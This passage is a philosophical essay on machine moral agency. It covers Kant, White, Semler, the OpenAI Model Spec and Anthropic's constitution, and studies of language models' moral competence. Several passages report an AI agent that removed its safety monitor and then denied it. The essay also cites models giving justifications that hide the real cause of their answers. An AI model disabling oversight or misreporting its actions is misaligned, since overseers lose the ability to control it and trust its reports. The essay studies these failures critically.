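If a machine always acted for the right reasons, it would never do wrong on purpose. Kant thought that a perfectly good being, such as God, would have no use for the word "ought", because it would already want to do whatever is right. In 1974 Versenyi applied this idea to robots, using the term "holy robots" for machines whose programmers had made the categorical imperative override everything else. Such a robot would have no selfish or compassionate impulses to distract it from duty.

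Allen, Varner and Zinser considered the same possibility in 2000. They recognised that, for Kant, being a moral agent seems to involve trying to be good, and so being able to fail. A machine that couldn't fail might therefore not be a true moral agent. They were willing to build such a machine anyway, although they thought it might be wrong to try to make a child incapable of failure. They said that people tolerate each other's lapses but will probably expect more of machines.

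White doubts that a machine that could never have acted otherwise could judge anyone's conduct, because part of moral thinking is looking back and imagining what would have happened if we had acted differently. In his view, this ability is closely tied to free will, so such a machine would lack it.

But an agent can imagine an act without being able to bring itself to do it. A chess program evaluates thousands of losing moves and rejects them. Most people could never bring themselves to torture a child, yet they understand what torture is and condemn those who do it. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that people can deserve praise for a good act even when they are so good that they couldn't have done anything else. White's objection therefore works against a machine that has no idea of the wrong options, such as a lift that can't leave its shaft, but not against one that understands those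 options and always rejects them.

Versenyi thought programmers could easily make a holy robot more human by letting other impulses occasionally override its moral programming, for example in a fixed percentage of cases or at random. He added that Kant couldn't say this differed from what happens in humans, because Kant had no explanation of how reason comes to move people. White replies that nobody else has fully explained this either. He thinks we should instead ask whether a mechanism could arrive at the moral law from experience, and he thinks Versenyi overlooked conscience as a candidate for such a mechanism.

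Versenyi's proposal also faces a simpler objection. Suppose a robot is programmed to break three promises in every hundred, chosen at random. Nothing tempted it, and it didn't put its own interests ahead of anyone else's. The broken promises are faults in the robot, like a lift sometimes stopping at the wrong floor, and we would have it repaired rather than blame it. For a robot to do wrong as people do, the wrongdoing has to come from what it wants and believes.

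Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that morality matters to us partly because we are weak, in that we have to struggle against our urges and are often unsure what is right. They wonder whether robots might be too consistent and tireless to be moral in the full sense. Struggle may matter for admiration, since we admire people more for telling the truth when they lose something by it. It is less plausible that moral agency requires struggle, because people don't stop being moral agents when honesty becomes easy for them.

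A robot's makers can keep it free of selfish temptation, but they can't guarantee that it will always know what to do in the ordinary world. The care robot may honestly weigh a patient's safety against her freedom and still get the answer wrong. So Allen, Varner and Zinser's infallible machine is possible only where its designers have foreseen every case, and a machine in that setting would hardly need moral judgment.

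### White's limited freedom

In White's theory, freedom is the limited control that conscience gives an agent over who it becomes. He calls conscience "a gentle handle on personal self-transformation". Each act changes both the agent and the world it will have to live in.

Suppose the care robot has a free hour, which it can spend recharging or talking to the patient it locked in. If it talks to her, it may learn how much she hated being locked in and become less willing to do it again. If it recharges, it will stay much as it was. After enough of these choices, two robots that started out identical could have quite different characters.

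One objection is that the robot's decision to talk to her depends on the character it already has, and that its earlier choices trace back to a first one that came entirely from its designers' settings. But a child's first choices also come from a character she didn't choose, and if freedom required us to create ourselves from nothing, nobody would be free. The historical condition requires only that the agent didn't acquire its values in a way that bypassed its own judgment or, in Mele's stricter version, that it isn't stuck with values someone else installed.

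An ACTWith agent would be stuck with at least one drive, towards comfortable, low-energy situations. This alone needn't stop it from acting freely, since people are stuck with a similar drive, and the drive doesn't determine what sort of character the agent develops. It matters more whether the agent can change its habit of opening or closing to other people, because in White's theory so much of its character depends on that habit.

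If designers fix this habit so that the robot always opens to everyone, it can't give up its concern for others, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument applies. If the robot can change the habit, it has the freedom White describes, but it could also become like Scrooge. So White has a better reason to reject machines that can't fail than his point about judging others. An agent with real control over who it becomes must be able to become worse, at least until its character is settled.

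White's reliance on exemplars creates a further difficulty. He says that the exemplars an agent meets limit what it can become. If the designers choose all of a robot's exemplars, and the robot reliably copies whatever it sees, then the designers still cause its character, through examples rather than code. Children imitate people too, but they usually meet many kinds of people, and as they grow up they learn to criticise even those they admire. A robot would need similar variety and a similar ability to criticise.

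Freedom in White's sense can therefore meet the historical condition, but the ACTWith cycle doesn't guarantee that it will. The robot must be able to revise the values its makers gave it, including its readiness to open to others, and it must have had experiences that gave it reason to reconsider them. If the care robot locks the door in its first week, it is acting on the company's values. If it locks the door after ten years in which it has questioned those values and could have given them up, it is much harder to say that the decision was the company's rather than its own.

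## Do today's language models meet the criteria?

The answer depends on whose criteria we use. Floridi and Sanders could count a chatbot as a moral agent at many levels of abstraction, since it interacts with people, works through a task without further prompting and seems to learn during a conversation. Véliz would exclude any model that can't feel. Semler's four capacities (acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them) make a more useful test, because applying them requires looking at what the models do.

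### From predicting text to following principles

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Semler, a good model given "My pet named Muffin is a" assigns "dog" a high probability and "lava" a low one. At this stage the model may continue a racist rant as fluently as a recipe. The developer then trains it to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, a model given written principles does much of the judging instead of people.

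Written principles therefore affect a model mainly by influencing which answers its training rewards. OpenAI publishes its principles in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It revised the document on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency (helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves) and care for those affected. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

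OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. But OpenAI limits what models may do with that judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise the possibility, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. It should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and report any disagreement openly.

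None of this requires GPT to be a moral agent. In an explanation written before the revision, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It says that if models chose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic, by contrast, says it wants its model, Claude, to be a genuinely good and wise agent. The constitution it published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on judgment and character. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on virtue. But Anthropic calls Claude's moral status, including whether anyone could wrong it, deeply uncertain. It also asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment, though Claude may refuse to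 take part in something it finds wrong.

White would probably compare both designs to a thermostat, because neither company lets its model overrule the people in charge. That seems too quick, because deference limits what an agent does without settling whether it understands the reasons. A junior doctor who has to defer to a consultant can still understand why a treatment is cruel and object to it.

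The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, so we can't answer that question by reading them. OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy because several considerations point to the same answer. This is a problem for testing as well as teaching. If honesty, kindness and the law all favour telling a customer about a fault, a model that recommends telling her may have responded to any of them, or to none.

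### Performance and competence

A model's moral performance is good if its outputs are morally appropriate. It has moral competence if it produces those outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. A student who copies the answers to an ethics exam shows good moral performance without moral competence.

The moral Turing test that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000 measures performance, because the judge sees only what the human and the machine did. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified version in 2024, in which American adults read moral evaluations by people and by a chatbot. The readers rated the chatbot's evaluations as better on almost every measure. When told that a computer had written some of them, the readers identified those more often than chance, possibly because they were better. The chatbot failed by the original rule because readers could identify its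 evaluations, but this hardly counts against its morals. Passing wouldn't have proved much either. As Semler points out, the training text is full of moral reasoning, so we should expect a model to write convincing moral judgments when asked.

Moor's standard looks more demanding, because it requires the machine to justify its decisions as persuasively as good human decision makers do. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Semler cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who put irrelevant hints in their prompts. In one set-up, the right answer to every sample question was A. Models then became more likely to answer A on the next question, and they justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

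People do this too, but with people, fluent and fitting speech was at least good evidence of a mind. Descartes thought it was the only reliable outward sign of thought, because he believed no machine could use words appropriately in every kind of situation (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Language models have weakened the inference from speech to a mind, which Moor's standard depends on.

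In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models, which identifies three obstacles:

- **The facsimile problem.** A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any.
- **Moral multidimensionality.** A good decision depends on many moral and non-moral considerations at once, and a competent agent has to respond to each of them in the right way.
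- **Moral pluralism.** People around the world reasonably disagree about morality, so a model that serves all of them has no single answer key.

An older result, GPT-4's score on the Defining Issues Test, illustrates the first obstacle. Microsoft researchers gave the model this test, in which people resolve a dilemma and choose the four most important considerations from a list. The test places them on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, and GPT-4 scored level with graduate students. But Kohlberg's theory is famous, and Semler notes that the training text very likely contained examples of the kind of reasoning that scores well. The researchers had written new dilemmas, but these were similar in structure to well-known ones. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, alongside tests that look for positive evidence of competence.

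### What researchers have been testing

Few existing evaluations do anything like this. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, covers 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They searched between March and July 2025, then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. The number of such papers has doubled about every 14 months since 2020.

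| What the evaluation did | Papers (of 69) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model for a verdict | 68 | 99% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for a justification | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Tested how the model weighs the morally relevant facts | 23 | 33% |
| Tested whether instructions can move the model to another moral outlook | 13 | 19% |
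| Asked whether a verdict was reasonable, without one right answer | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |
| Gave the model raw information to search for moral issues | 1 | 1% |

The last row probably matters most. Nearly every paper gives the model a case in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues call "moral packaging". For example, the question of whether a nurse may read her neighbour's medical file out of curiosity already includes most of the facts needed to answer it. A much harder test would be to give the model a month of hospital access logs, ask for a summary of busy periods, and see whether it mentions that one nurse keeps opening the file of a man who isn't on her ward.

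The survey, which covers papers from 2025 and earlier, shows that researchers had hardly tried the harder test, not that models would fail it. Still, it means that a high score on most of these tests is little evidence of moral sensitivity, which Semler counts as the first part of responding to moral reasons.

Snoswell and colleagues also argue that models understand morality far better than they behave, and call the difference a "capability overhang". Semler would object to the word "understand", but the agent that removed its safety monitor could presumably have written a good essay on why an agent shouldn't do that. Snoswell and colleagues hope developers can use a model's moral understanding to help train its conduct, because checking an answer is easier than producing a good one.

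### How context changes a verdict

Haas and colleagues' second obstacle is the subject of an experiment by Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with dilemmas that each set a moral rule against something else. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then changed the description in one of three ways:

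- A consequentialist change spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example by adding "to prevent greater loss of life".
- An emotional change describes the victims' suffering vividly.
- A relational change replaces strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages become "your family".

After checking the results by hand, they had 302 dilemmas with 585 variations. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions. This gave them the probability that a model would break the rule, and they measured the effect of a change as

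shift = P(breaks the rule | changed version) − P(breaks the rule | original version)

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers about strangers and 18 of 60 about family, the shift is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly followed the rule. Nearly all of them became more likely to break it after each kind of change, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large for strict models as for lax ones. On average, the consequentialist changes had the largest effect and the relational changes the smallest.

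Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, whose answers shifted most in response to family (12.2 points), then vivid suffering (10.5), and least in response to the stated benefit (8.3). A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas without its answers shifting when theirs did. GPT-4o Mini matched the majority view on 65 per cent of the originals. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it on 35 per cent, but its answers followed people's emotional shifts more closely (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini).

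The experiment shows that context affects the models' verdicts, but reasons-responsiveness requires the right parts of the context to affect them. The rewriting was supposed to leave the outcomes unchanged. Killing the leader saves the hostages in both versions, so an agent that had already considered this should hardly change its verdict on reading it again. The models' largest shift therefore came from a change that added little or no new reason. The relational change adds a better one, since most people think we owe more to our families than to strangers. But a language model has no family. It may be imitating or advising a person who does, and we can't tell which from the question.

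People's answers also shifted in response to the stated benefit, so the shift doesn't distinguish the models from ordinary moral agents. It does suggest testing for competence by changing a reason while keeping the wording as similar as possible, then changing the wording while keeping the reason. Sauter and Schirmer did much of the second part by averaging over question forms and orders, because earlier work had found that models' answers depend on these.

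### Could performance be enough?

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) thinks that before deploying a language model we should ask only whether its behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do, not whether it has some inner competence. Brophy assumes that such models are not moral agents at all. Brophy also argues that the older criteria for artificial moral agents, including transparency, predictability and human-like explanation, assumed a machine whose rules we could read. A language model has billions of parameters and no such rules to inspect.

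Brophy's ten replacement criteria are functional. The model's conduct should agree with widely accepted moral principles (moral concordance) and fit the situation (context sensitivity). It should keep to its values despite biases in its data (normative integrity) and respect that moral views differ (metaethical awareness). It should withstand attack (system resilience), accept correction (corrigibility), work independently within ethical limits (functional autonomy) and give some useful insight into its decisions (partial transparency). It should also go beyond the moral ideas in its training data (moral imagination) and be trustworthy, a criterion that draws several of the others together. Brophy illustrates the criteria with imagined scenarios involving an autonomous public bus, and reports that ChatGPT-4o already handled these scenarios impressively.

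Brophy accepts that a model may make up its explanations after the event, and proposes to judge them by whether they are good justifications, which he calls "sound confabulation". Suppose the bus makes an unscheduled stop beside a hospital and gives the explanation that a passenger looked faint. If she did, the explanation justifies the stop. But if the bus stopped because it had learned to associate hospitals with stopping, it may drive on when someone faints outside a cinema. The passengers can use the explanation to decide whether this stop was right, but the bus company needs the real cause to predict when the bus will stop in future. So Brophy's criteria are sensible conditions for deployment, but there is still a practical reason to care about competence.

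Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, reaches a similar position from Kant. Critics say Kant's rules ignore context. A rule against breaking promises, for example, seems to bind even someone who promised under duress. Some Kantians answer that practical judgment tells us which facts belong in the maxim we are testing. According to Niccum (2025), in *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu argues in a 2025 paper that AI systems lack practical judgment but have something that functions in its place. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes each word in light of the words around it. A model could therefore form maxims that include the morally important facts, and behave as a Kantian agent would without being one. Sanwoolu compares this to children who copy honest adults before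 they are fully moral agents.

The inference from sensitivity to context to practical judgment is weak. A transformer is sensitive to whatever in the context helped it predict text or produce responses that people approved of, including the order of the options in a question. Practical judgment requires picking out the relevant features. Someone with good judgment would notice that a promise was made at gunpoint and ignore the colour of the gun. Researchers have to test whether a model selects well, because they can't infer it from the architecture. Sanwoolu's conclusion that alignment doesn't require moral agency could still be right, because a model might learn to select well enough for alignment.

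### Objections that a better model could answer

Semler completed her case against current systems in January 2025. It begins with intentional action. We explain why someone buys avocados by saying she wants to make guacamole, but we explain an alarm clock by what its makers designed it to do. On what Semler considers the most plausible version of Daniel Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is useful for explaining its behaviour. She argues that attributing them to chatbots isn't useful, because their design explains more.

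Her evidence was good at the time. Small changes in a prompt could produce quite different answers. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot never settled on an object, and each time someone regenerated its reply, it named a different one that fitted its earlier answers. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that models decoded a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase, and sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order. We would expect a next-token predictor to behave this way, and it's hard to say what beliefs would lead a thinker to do so.

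Semler also considered the view that beliefs are internal representations that take part in something like ordinary reasoning. She cited models that had learned "A is B" but couldn't work out "B is A", and models whose accuracy at multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer. OpenAI's o1, the newest model she discussed, did better at planning but still struggled with longer problems.

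Most of these premises are out of date. Language models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When an agent on such a task sees a test fail, looks for the cause, tries a repair and runs the test again, the simplest way to predict its next step is to assume that it wants the test to pass. The agent is also predicting the next token, but that description doesn't help us predict which file it will open. Semler herself warns against supposing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. By her own standard of usefulness, there is now a good case for attributing at least some beliefs and desires to language models doing such work.

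Other parts of the evidence were never decisive. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards. In a game of twenty questions, a model that can keep private notes can write down its object, say "teapot", before the first question and stick to it. Semler also objects that a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it stops learning once the conversation ends. Memory systems already reduce this limitation, and the revised Model Spec includes guidance on how GPT should use memories of past chats. In any case, a person who can no longer form lasting memories may still act intentionally and do wrong.

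Semler's premises about morality are less dated. She divides reasons-responsiveness into three abilities: noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons and acting on them. She grants that chatbots had some of the first ability in 2024, but she requires an agent to use it whatever it is doing. A model asked for help with code that would break into someone else's website should notice this even if the user never mentions bad intentions. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can do this, because a mathematical problem normally states the relevant facts. It also doesn't show that models have stopped giving up correct answers when users push back with bad arguments, as they often did in a 2023 experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun that Semler cites. Better reasoning should help, but someone needs to test this with moral questions.

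Semler's most interesting objection concerns the second ability. Suppose a man keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He has a reason not to tell it, but it isn't a moral one. She thinks all of a chatbot's reasons are like this. RLHF rewards the chatbot for answers that people rank highly, so it would give sexist answers if people had ranked those highly. At best it acts in accordance with moral reasons, and only if the people ranking its answers are decent.

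This is a fair description of what the training rewards, but it doesn't settle what the model learns. A girl who practises sums for gold stars may end up caring only about the stars, or she may learn arithmetic. We could find out by marking a wrong answer with a star and seeing whether she repeats it. Semler replies that children go on to reflect critically on what adults taught them, and she doubts that pattern recognition and RLHF could produce that capacity. Researchers can test this prediction with cases in which the likely raters would approve of an answer for a bad reason, such as that it flatters them or matches a prejudice common in their country. A model that tracked only approval would give the answer they favoured. If the model reliably objected, and its objections followed the facts of each case, the comparison with the man and his joke would no longer fit.

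The third ability is control. Semler compares a system that can't overcome its training goals to someone with a severe addiction, who sees the reason to stop but doesn't. The agent that removed its monitor might have lacked this control, or it might never have treated the monitor as something it had a reason to leave alone, and its behavior would look the same in both cases. Either way, OpenAI's disclosure shows that an agent able to do valuable work could still fail at something its makers clearly cared about.

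On Hills's account, moral understanding means being able to follow and give explanations, and to draw the right conclusions in similar but new cases. Semler cited a study in which GPT-4 and other models gave moral and legal judgments that correlated with people's but differed from them systematically. Semler also cited a benchmark on justice, duties and virtues on which earlier models did badly. Better models can correct these failures, and a system that reasons well could do everything on Hills's list. But a model could do all of this when given a case and still not use what it knows unless asked.

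### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on how well models perform:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Making a commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard an action as one's own.
3. An agent with both has the kind of free will that responsibility needs.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither.
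5. So they can't be morally responsible.

Intrinsic intentionality means that a state is about something for the agent itself. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences are likewise about things only for the people who use them.

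The title refers to how a model produces each token. The model gives every possible token i a score z_i, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how spread out the probabilities are. A program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model for a patient's home address, the only possible replies are "No" and "Yes", and their scores are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the model refuses 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 it refuses 88 per cent of the time. Keshet argues that when the same prompt gets a "No" on Monday and a "Yes" on Tuesday, the model hasn't weighed the matter again and changed its mind. The draw came out differently.

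That is right about the draw, since choosing at random doesn't make anyone free. But the argument can't rest on the draw, because the program can also take the highest-scoring token every time. If a model considers reasons at all, it does so in the computation that gives "No" the higher score, which may include thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning. Keshet replies that this too is statistical selection, since training taught the model only to continue text plausibly. Here Keshet seems to confuse how a process arose with what it does. Humans can weigh reasons even though evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants.

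Keshet's point about ownership is stronger. An agent that makes a promise can later recognise it as its own, keep it, or admit to having broken it. One model may hold a million conversations at once, with no single point of view from which to answer for all of them. Some philosophers have suggested that each conversation might be a separate agent. Semler finds it implausible that a prompt could turn something that isn't an agent into one, though she thinks an application built on a model is a better candidate than the model itself. The difficulty is also practical. If an agent removes a monitor and a new session with no record of this denies it, the denial is false but not a lie. Developers could deal with much of this by giving an agent a lasting memory, a record of its commitments and one continuous task history. The agent could then say truthfully what it had done and promised, and act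 accordingly.

Keshet would answer that it still wouldn't mean anything to the agent. Part of that answer concerns grounding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people using it. It chats convincingly until the other person asks how to make a weapon from the materials to hand. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never come across the things the words refer to. Better systems could help here too. Models now take in images and sound, and agents run programs and see what happens. Keshet cites evidence that models with several kinds of input still rely too heavily on text, but developers can work on that fault.

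If they succeed, a robot might see the dog, say so, notice that it was a fox and correct itself. For a functionalist such as Semler, that would be strong evidence that its words are about the dog. Keshet could still say that they are about the dog only for us. No improvement to the robot could answer this objection, because anything it did or said could be interpreted the same way. The objection has the same weakness as the claim that a moral agent must be conscious, because we have never observed intrinsic intentionality in another person either. We credit other people with it because they behave as we do and are made as we are, and a robot could be like us only in how it behaves.

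## Is moral agency found in a machine or granted to it?

If nothing a robot did could ever show that it means what it says, we may be wrong to look for moral agency inside it. Some philosophers think the search for criteria was a mistake from the start. In their view, people grant moral agency through the way they treat each other and the things they live with.

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, imagines a robot gardener that shows every sign of distress when its owner mistreats it for poor weeding. A realist thinks there are correct answers to whether the robot suffers and whether the owner wrongs it, even if nobody can discover them. A social relationist thinks there are no correct answers beyond the attitudes society comes to adopt. The same dispute arises about agency. Suppose the robot promises to water a neighbour's tomatoes, fails to do it and apologises,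 and the whole street holds it to its promises and accepts its apologies. The realist would say there is still a further question about whether the robot did wrong, and the social relationist would deny it.

### Standing as a relation

The relationists Torrance has in mind are Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. White quotes a 2010 passage in which Coeckelbergh says that moral consideration is "attributed to entities within social relations" rather than intrinsic to them. In his view, the identities of humans and robots depend on their relations with others, so we can't first establish what a robot is and then work out how to treat it. Coeckelbergh has also written about "virtual" moral agency, and proposes asking whether a robot appears to us as a morally responsible agent rather than whether it has the right capacities.

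Gunkel considers the idea, which Semler traces from Emmanuel Levinas to Slavoj Žižek, that ethics may come before ontology, the study of what exists. On this view, we first take something seriously as a member of the moral community, and only afterwards credit it with the properties that would justify doing so.

This fits much of ordinary life. Parents don't test a newborn's capacities before they talk to it, and nobody demands proof that a new colleague has a mind. But relational accounts are mostly about moral patients, and Semler notes that their defenders may not want to extend them to agents. Extending them is hard because a community can decide to protect a forest without expecting anything from it, while people who hold the gardener to its promise expect it to remember, explain itself and do better. If the robot isn't capable of these things, their goodwill can't make it capable.

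### Could people simply decide?

Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller more directly leave it to people to decide whether a computer is a moral agent. On Semler's account, they hold that the moral status of computer systems isn't a matter of truth, so we would never have to call a computer a moral agent, whatever features it had. Their reason is that computer systems are never fully independent of their designers. Johnson had argued in 2006 that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

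Semler gives the familiar reply that people aren't fully independent of their genes and parents either. Johnson and Miller's reason is also a problem for their own conclusion. If computers can't be moral agents because they depend on their designers, that is a fact about computers, and there is nothing left for us to decide.

Semler also argues that a community can't decide arbitrarily whether a machine is a moral agent. If it counts humans as moral agents because they understand moral reasons and respond to them, it has to count a machine that does the same. People can choose whether to build such a machine, but they have no say in whether it meets the standard once it's built.

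Some of our practices with moral agents depend on both a decision and a fact, as driving licences do. The authorities grant the licence and decide how hard the test is, but they can't make anyone able to drive. Similarly, England holds children criminally responsible from the age of ten and Germany from fourteen, but nobody thinks this is because German children mature four years later.

### Behdadi and Munthe change the question

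In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) want philosophers to ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding each other responsible, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. They think we could have this debate without using the term "moral agent".

Their main reason is that people in the existing debate often mean different things by "moral agent". On what Behdadi and Munthe call the standard view, a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. Functionalists such as Floridi and Sanders require only the behaviour that others treat as a sign of these. Michael and Susan Anderson think a machine can do the morally correct thing, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without being responsible for it. Other philosophers assume that a moral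 agent must be responsible. Coeckelbergh and Bernd Stahl suggest that a machine might be responsible without being a moral agent, if holding it responsible served social goals. The positions are so hard to sort that Behdadi and Munthe list the same paper by Coeckelbergh both among those that require consciousness and among those that don't.

They also doubt that settling the dispute would change what we do. Johansson allows that moral agency may require mental states. But we recognise such states in other people only by what we can observe, so Johansson would treat anything that shows the usual signs as if it had them. Anyone who accepts this will treat a machine the same way whichever theory is true. Behdadi and Munthe add that it is better to include some machines that aren't moral agents than to exclude some that are. Whether it is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do.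 If a bank wrongly treated its loan program as a moral agent, the program might apologise to customers who needed an explanation from the bank.

The new question could arise at a hospital that uses an AI system to plan drug doses. After a patient dies, the hospital has to decide whether the system should give evidence at the inquiry and whether it should apologise to the family. Behdadi and Munthe would have the hospital consider how valuable the system's work is, what harm it might do and how including it would affect people's relations with each other. They mention several models for including machines. Sven Nyholm proposes that machines share agency and responsibility with the humans they work with, and John Sullins, like Danielson, compares robots to trained dogs. For a very advanced machine that keeps learning, Behdadi and Munthe prefer the comparison with a child, whom we hold responsible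 for more as she grows up.

Their approach leads to what they call a demarcation problem. Any criterion that keeps the wrong machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it. If we require a lasting memory, we exclude many chatbots but also people with amnesia. If we require a fluent account of one's reasons, we include the chatbots and exclude someone who has lost her speech after a stroke. Behdadi and Munthe aren't sure how serious the problem is. It is probably less serious if we choose criteria for one practice at a time. For example, someone with amnesia can't be relied on to remember a promise for a year, but can still apologise for being rude a moment ago.

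Semler answers that if people disagree about a concept, they should clarify it, because we still need to know which entities can act morally. The hospital's questions do depend on capacities. The system's evidence is useful only if it can report accurately why it chose the dose, and its apology means little unless it can see what was wrong with the dose. But Behdadi and Munthe can accept this, since they allow people to appeal to rationality, consciousness and the other capacities when they argue about a practice. Their question is also easier to answer in parts, because the hospital could let the system give evidence without first settling whether it can apologise.

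The new question can't entirely replace the old one, because we also want to know who deserves blame. Behdadi and Munthe themselves ask whether, if social value is enough to justify holding a machine responsible, we should also hold infants responsible when that would be useful. Most people would refuse, because an infant doesn't deserve blame. To explain why, we have to say what the infant lacks, which means asking again what makes something a moral agent.

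### Semler's case against relational accounts

Semler also objects more generally that our relationships with others depend on their capacities. Some people now keep pigs as pets and have come to think more highly of them. A relationist might say that the relationship raised the pigs' moral status, but people can form such relationships with pigs because pigs are intelligent and can learn, and they had these abilities before anyone kept one as a pet. Someone may also begin to form a relationship with a voice on the telephone, then discover that it is automated. She will conclude that she was mistaken about the voice, but a relationist will find it hard to explain what her mistake was.

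Relational accounts can also make exclusion look justified. Dominant groups have denied that other people belonged to the moral community because those people supposedly couldn't have the right relations with its members. A relationist could reply that oppressors appealed to capacities too, as when slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were less rational. Claims about capacities do need care, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, could refute this one by giving a speech. If his standing had depended on the slaveholders' attitudes, no speech could have shown that they were wrong about it.

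Semler's remaining objection is that relational accounts are unreliable for unfamiliar beings. We have no history with a new kind of robot, so we would have to rely on our first impressions, and irrelevant features such as cuteness can influence those. Companies that want us to use their products have a reason to exploit this.

### What makes people see a moral agent?

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies of what leads people to perceive moral agency in machines such as AI systems, drones and robots. Human-like behaviour promotes this perception or may be a first step towards it. The machine's appearance, the medium in which people encounter it and the observer's characteristics, such as age, may also matter. The surrounding culture has an effect, as does whether the machine has a military or other high-stakes role.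 Overall, people seem to credit machines with "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency.

Designers control many of these features. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, a language model seems more human-like to its users if it expresses emotions, offers personal views and sounds confident, particularly when it gives moral advice. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* cites evidence that people respond to cute avatars with more warmth and forgiveness. A company could therefore make its customers more forgiving by giving its software's avatar bigger eyes, without improving the software's understanding of right and wrong.

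Perceived moral agency is also difficult to measure. Researchers developed a direct measure only recently and have seldom used it, so Tok and colleagues also consider indirect signs, such as whether people blame the machine. But harsh judgments don't always indicate that people see a moral agent. In the experiments reported in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants generally perceived more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI. The researchers suggest that people may condemn the AI more strongly because they see it as less of a moral agent, able to do only what its programmers told it to do.

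How people judge an AI can also depend on what they are asked. In an experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI as less moral than a human facing the same dilemma (average scores of 53 and 62), but their ratings of how permissible or wrong the conduct was didn't differ significantly.

Even a perfect measure would show only what people perceive. Suppose two people watch the same drone and only one of them sees a moral agent. A relationist could reply that an impression in a laboratory isn't a relationship, and that what matters is how people and machines treat each other over many years. This is a better reply than saying that the drone is a moral agent for one person and not for the other, which would mean that the two aren't really disagreeing, though they would surely think they were.

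### Practices that produce capacities

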